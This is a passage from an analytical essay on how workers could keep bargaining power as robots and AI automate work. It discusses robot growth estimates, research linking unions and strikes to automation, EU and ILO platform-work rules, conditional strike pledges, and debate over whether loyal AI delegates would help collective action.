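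Davidson and Hadshar think that once robots can do all physical work, the number of robots could double in about a year, whereas the most recent doubling took six. They base this on two rough estimates, one comparing what American manufacturing produces with the value of its equipment, and the other calculating how soon a humanoid robot could pay for its own construction. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* uses government data on what industries buy from one another and also finds that fully automated output would double roughly every year.

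Workers could remain necessary for years even if the number of robots doubled every year. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots have ever been built. Growing from there to 100 million would take about ten doublings, or ten years at that rate. After seven years there would be about 13 million robots, and nearly 90 million more would arrive in the last three. Workers who judged the danger by the number of robots around them could feel safe for most of the decade.

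The ten-year estimate changes a great deal under other assumptions. Davidson and Hadshar expect growth to speed up as robots become cheaper to make. If the growth rate doubled after every three doublings, the same increase would take about five and a half years. But the estimate also assumes that the economy puts all its output into further growth, as one of them acknowledged in a reply to a reader. If the economy kept consuming 80% of its output, as it does today, each doubling would take five times as long, and ten doublings would take fifty years.

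The count also starts only when robots are good enough. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, one speaker argues that dancing is fairly easy for robots, but today's humanoids can't handle objects nearly as well as human hands. If dexterity turns out to be the hard part, people who repair pipes or turn patients in bed could keep their leverage much longer than people who move standard-sized boxes.

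### Do strikes bring the robots sooner?

Using leverage might make it run out faster, if employers respond to strong unions by buying machines. Presidente (2022), in *Institutions, Holdup and Automation*, sets out why they would. A firm buys its equipment before it bargains over wages, and workers can demand more if the equipment would be worth little without them. Let V be the value of what a worker produces, K the cost of the equipment, s the share of that cost the firm would lose if production stopped, and b the workers' bargaining power, between 0 and 1. Then

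wage = b × (V − K × (1 − s))

Say a firm buys equipment for $60 to produce output worth $100, and it has the same bargaining power as its workers. If the firm could resell the equipment at full price, wages would be $20 and the firm would make $20. If it couldn't resell the equipment at all, wages would be $50 and the firm would lose $10. A firm that expects this loss will buy robots if they can do the work, or invest less if they can't.

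To test this, Presidente compared robot purchases across 18 industries in 35 wealthy economies between 1993 and 2015. Where equipment was hard to resell, stronger labour rights were associated with roughly 0.2 to 0.4 extra robots a year for every thousand workers. The same was true of stronger employee representation and wider union agreements, but the share of workers in unions made no significant difference. Presidente does not claim to have shown cause and effect. If his explanation is right, though, employers have the strongest reason to remove workers' leverage where it is greatest. Car making was one of the two industries with the most hard-to-resell equipment, which fits Hyundai's interest in robots.

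The link between strikes and automation varies by country. *The robots strike back* (2026), a study of 14 European countries between 1992 and 2017, found no conclusive evidence that strikes directly predict the adoption of robots. Strikes were associated with more automation where the law largely leaves employers and workers to settle disputes themselves, and with slower automation where regulation and cooperation are stronger. A strike might therefore delay automation in Germany but speed it up in Britain, although a correlation across countries can't show what any particular strike would do.

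Unions may also slow the transfer of decisions to software, a change that matters more for control than the use of robots. *Labor Unions and AI Investment*, by Park, Lee and colleagues, found that American companies invested more cautiously in AI after their workers unionised, especially where staff felt their jobs were insecure. Unions also seemed to increase the value companies gained from AI, so employers have less reason to see a union's questions as mere obstruction.

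How a union uses its influence depends partly on who belongs to it. *Unions and the Political Economy of Automation* (Parker, 2022) found that unions covering many occupations cautiously accepted automation, while single-craft unions opposed it more militantly. A joint union of drivers and dispatchers would be better at uniting people affected at different times, but it might be more willing to accept automation. Worker representation can also protect people without keeping robots out. In Germany, where staff can elect works councils to represent them, *Organized Labor Versus Robots* (Findeisen, Dauth and Schlenker, 2025) found that existing workers were less likely to lose their jobs during automation at plants with a council.

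Robots weaken unions in turn. *Robots, restructuring, and union retreat* (Agnolin, Anelli and colleagues, IZA World of Labor) covers 15 Western European countries between 2002 and 2018 and finds that union membership fell more in regions more exposed to robots. This was mostly because jobs had moved from large factories to shops, hotels and care work, where unions had always been weak, rather than because workers in the automated industries had left their unions. The illustration above therefore probably needs another falling line, for the workers' ability to organise.

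Under American law, an employer may permanently hire other workers to replace people who strike over pay. OnLabor's *Automation as Retaliation* finds the law ambiguous on whether the employer may permanently replace them with machines. The article proposes that an employer who automates during a strike should have to prove a legitimate business reason. That rule would make it harder to use a strike as an opportunity to automate, though it would not stop automation.

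### Making the loss visible sooner

If workers recognised a loss of control earlier, they would have more time to act, even if robots advanced just as fast. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring human influence directly. For the economy, they suggest tracking AI's share of national output separately from the shares of labour and capital, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, and how much money those systems spend without supervision. For the state, they suggest tracking the complexity of new laws as a rough sign of whether people can still understand them.

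National figures would mean little to a driver, but the haulage firm could publish how many schedules its own managers changed last year, which would be more informative than how many they approved. The figure should be compared with a fixed baseline, such as the software's first year. Managers could still improve it by changing a few trivial routes, so a union would also want to know which changes the software had recommended against.

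Workers are unlikely to get such figures unless the law or a contract requires employers to provide them. *Strike while AI is hot*, from the British think tank IPPR, calls for a law that would make employers disclose their use of AI to staff and consult them, or even negotiate, before introducing it. Unlike private messages with the same content, a notice to the whole workforce would also create common knowledge.

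Disclosure can also become so routine that workers ignore it. If the firm sent forty notices a year about minor updates, drivers might miss the one announcing that the last dispatcher had lost the right to cancel a route. A short list of changes that always trigger a meeting would avoid this, and the loss of a human veto would be a natural first item.

Kulveit and colleagues also propose laws that require human oversight of critical decisions, but they expect limits on AI to serve mostly as stopgaps. The more money a limit costs firms, the harder they will try to get round it, and countries that adopt it may fall behind those that don't. A stopgap could still help a lot here, because in the illustration the drivers would gain a year to act for each year earlier that recognition came.

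### Letting workers reach one another

The European Union has gone furthest in giving scattered workers a legal right to communicate. Its 2024 Platform Work Directive requires platforms to let the people who work through them contact one another and their representatives privately and securely, and it bars platforms from reading or monitoring the messages. An organiser would no longer have to find couriers by waiting outside restaurants or using a Facebook group that the company might be watching.

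The directive also covers recognition and control, with rights to information about automated systems, to human review of significant decisions and to contest decisions that affect working conditions (The Brussels Times, *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive*, 2026). Human review keeps a person in place who can overrule the software, a safeguard that none of the couriers' strikes described earlier had won. But it applies only to decisions about workers, so it would not have saved the rural pharmacies' deliveries.

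Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. A day earlier, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) reported that only Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had done so, and that about half of the other 24 were still debating legislation. All but four states missed the deadline (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*), including Hungary (Haász, 2026, *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre*). Stawiska also reports unions' warnings that some governments plan to weaken existing labour laws. Governments had two years to adopt rules they had already agreed on, and one more year of delay would use up a third of the longest period in the illustration.

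Similar rules may spread beyond Europe. On 12 June 2026 the International Labour Organization (ILO), a United Nations agency in which governments, employers and unions negotiate standards, adopted its first convention on platform work. Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026) reports that the vote was 406 to 8, with 36 abstentions, and that the convention covers subjects including pay, safety, social security and algorithmic management. EZA's *114th ILO Conference adopts Convention on platform work* (2026) says the convention applies to platform workers whether or not the law counts them as employees. This closes a loophole that platforms have relied on, but only in countries that ratify the convention.

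Simet and Bacciarelli cite an estimate that about 43 million people in the EU work through apps. Most people who could stop a port or a hospital don't work through apps, and neither the directive nor the convention would give the haulage firm's employees a protected channel. They can talk in the canteen, which may serve them better as long as the firm doesn't put microphones there.

### Rights to bargain over AI

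Workers who know what is happening and can talk to one another may still have no right to negotiate about it. Poydock and Sanders argue in *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI* (Economic Policy Institute, November 2026) that workers are best placed to see how AI affects their jobs, and that unions let them act on what they see. They point to contracts that already limit surveillance or protect workers from displacement. They want Congress to pass the PRO Act, a long-standing bill that would make unions easier to form.

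The bill would also ban the permanent replacement of strikers, which would lower the cost of striking, c, in the regime-change game. It would let unions strike in support of workers at other companies, so electricians on a data-centre site could lawfully strike in support of an insurer's clerks, though the bill would not give them a reason to do so.

IPPR proposes new bargaining rights and seats for workers on company boards. A worker on the board of the software-run warehouse would have heard beforehand about the plan to abolish the director's post, which would have helped workers recognise the loss of control sooner. The seat might not change the outcome, since research cited by Presidente found that worker directors had only a limited effect on investment.

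IPPR suggests a levy that would pay into a personal fund for people who change jobs often. Workers could spend the fund on union membership, training or legal help, and take it with them to the next job. This would ease the problem of turnover. If workers stayed in the union when they moved to another warehouse, the union could keep growing and might come to cover many employers that use the same software.

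All these proposals need a government willing to pass them, and unions have wanted stronger bargaining rights since long before AI. Unions can get some of the same protection by contract, as the hotel workers did with their technology clause, but only where they are already strong enough to threaten a strike.

### Pledges that bind only if enough people sign

Workers could solve some of the coordination problem without any new law by signing a pledge to strike that takes effect only if a set number of others sign it too. Kickstarter works this way, taking backers' money only if a project reaches its target. Kulveit and colleagues recommend investing in tools for collective cooperation and bargaining, and a conditional pledge is one of the simplest.

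In the earlier warehouse example, the director's return is worth $2,000 to each of the 1,000 workers, and a week on strike costs each striker $750. We assume that 600 strikers are enough to win and that the pledge takes effect at 600 signatures.

| Number of others who sign | This worker signs | This worker doesn't sign |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 599 | $0 | $0 |
| Exactly 599 | gains $1,250 | $0 |
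| 600 or more | gains $1,250 | gains $2,000 |

The pledge removes the fear of walking out alone, because signers lose nothing if too few people join, but workers may still be tempted to free-ride. A self-interested worker who expects at least 599 others to sign should sign only if the chance of exactly 599 others signing is above 37.5% (750 ÷ 2,000). In a workforce of 1,000, that chance will usually be far smaller.

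Requiring everyone to sign would make each signature decisive, but a single refusal would defeat the plan. Even if each of 1,000 workers were 99.9% certain to sign, the chance that all of them would sign is only about 37%. Unanimity is more practical in a small group. If the warehouse could not open without its night loading crew of six, those workers could agree that the pledge binds them only if all six sign, and each would know that refusing would prevent the strike.

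The organisers would have to decide who can see the list. A public count helps workers who are waiting for others, but the Hong Kong experiment suggests that some people stay away when they expect a large turnout. Publishing names would also let the employer dismiss the first signatories. A lawyer or a union could hold the list and reveal it only once it reached 600 names. Enforcing the pledge would be harder, since few courts would order anybody to strike, but a deposit that strikers get back afterwards would discourage people from breaking it.

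Workers could also pledge to act when a specific event occurs. The haulage firm's drivers could agree now to stop work in the first month in which no human can cancel a route. They would be setting this test while they still remember human dispatchers and still have leverage, so a gradual shift in what seems normal would not change it. Younger drivers who had never signed the pledge might not feel bound by it, so the union would need to renew it every few years.

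### A loyal AI for every worker

AI might solve the problem if everyone had a system that faithfully represented their interests. Kulveit and colleagues include such "AI delegates" among the approaches worth developing. A driver's delegate could read the firm's notices, work out who really makes the decisions, and confer with a thousand other delegates in minutes. Recognition and common knowledge would then take the driver almost no effort.

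David Duvenaud, one of the paper's authors, doubts that this would be enough. He thinks that even if the representatives were completely loyal, they might fail to solve collective action problems in people's favour. For example, if several towns were in an arms race and each had its own AI diplomat, the diplomats might negotiate a settlement, but they might also compete to be the first to commit to a threat. A town with a weaker diplomat could refuse a complicated deal for fear that it hid a trap.

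Duvenaud also compares people to monkeys who live in a valuable forest beside a human city, with some humans as their loyal advocates. The advocates can see the city buying up the forest. But they have less time to create wealth than humans who look after only themselves, so they become a small, weak constituency, and the monkeys eventually have to sell.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, is more hopeful. He thinks that people could largely avoid disempowerment if everyone had a loyal AI controlling their assets and power, and that at some point these AIs would start working on the problem for them, as a good adviser would. Duvenaud is not certain that Greenblatt is wrong, and thinks the answer depends on whether collective action gets easier or harder when everyone becomes more capable at the same time.

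The warehouse suggests that loyalty to individuals could either hinder or help collective action. If a worker asked whether to join the strike over the director, a representative that served only that worker's financial interests would do Olson's calculation and advise staying at work. If the employer offered the worker $5,000 to break with the others, the representative might recommend taking the money. A thousand such representatives could bring about the outcome that all their owners wanted to avoid. But they would also foresee this, and could draw up a conditional pledge, verify every signature and watch for anyone who broke it. Whether they did would depend partly on whether workers and the law let them make binding promises.

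Researchers could test Duvenaud's question on a small scale by paying groups of people to play a game in which everyone gains if enough players give something up. Some groups would have AI representatives, and in half of those groups an opponent with an equally capable AI would try to buy off individual players. If the representatives raised cooperation only in the groups without an opponent, Greenblatt's hope would depend on workers having better AI than their employer, which they probably couldn't afford.

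The monkeys' advocates also fail because the city doesn't need anything that monkeys can do, which has little to do with intelligence. Drivers are in a better position as long as the firm needs them to drive. If they got loyal representatives in the fourth year of the illustration, the representatives might organise a successful strike in an afternoon, but the same representatives would have much less to bargain with in the seventh year.
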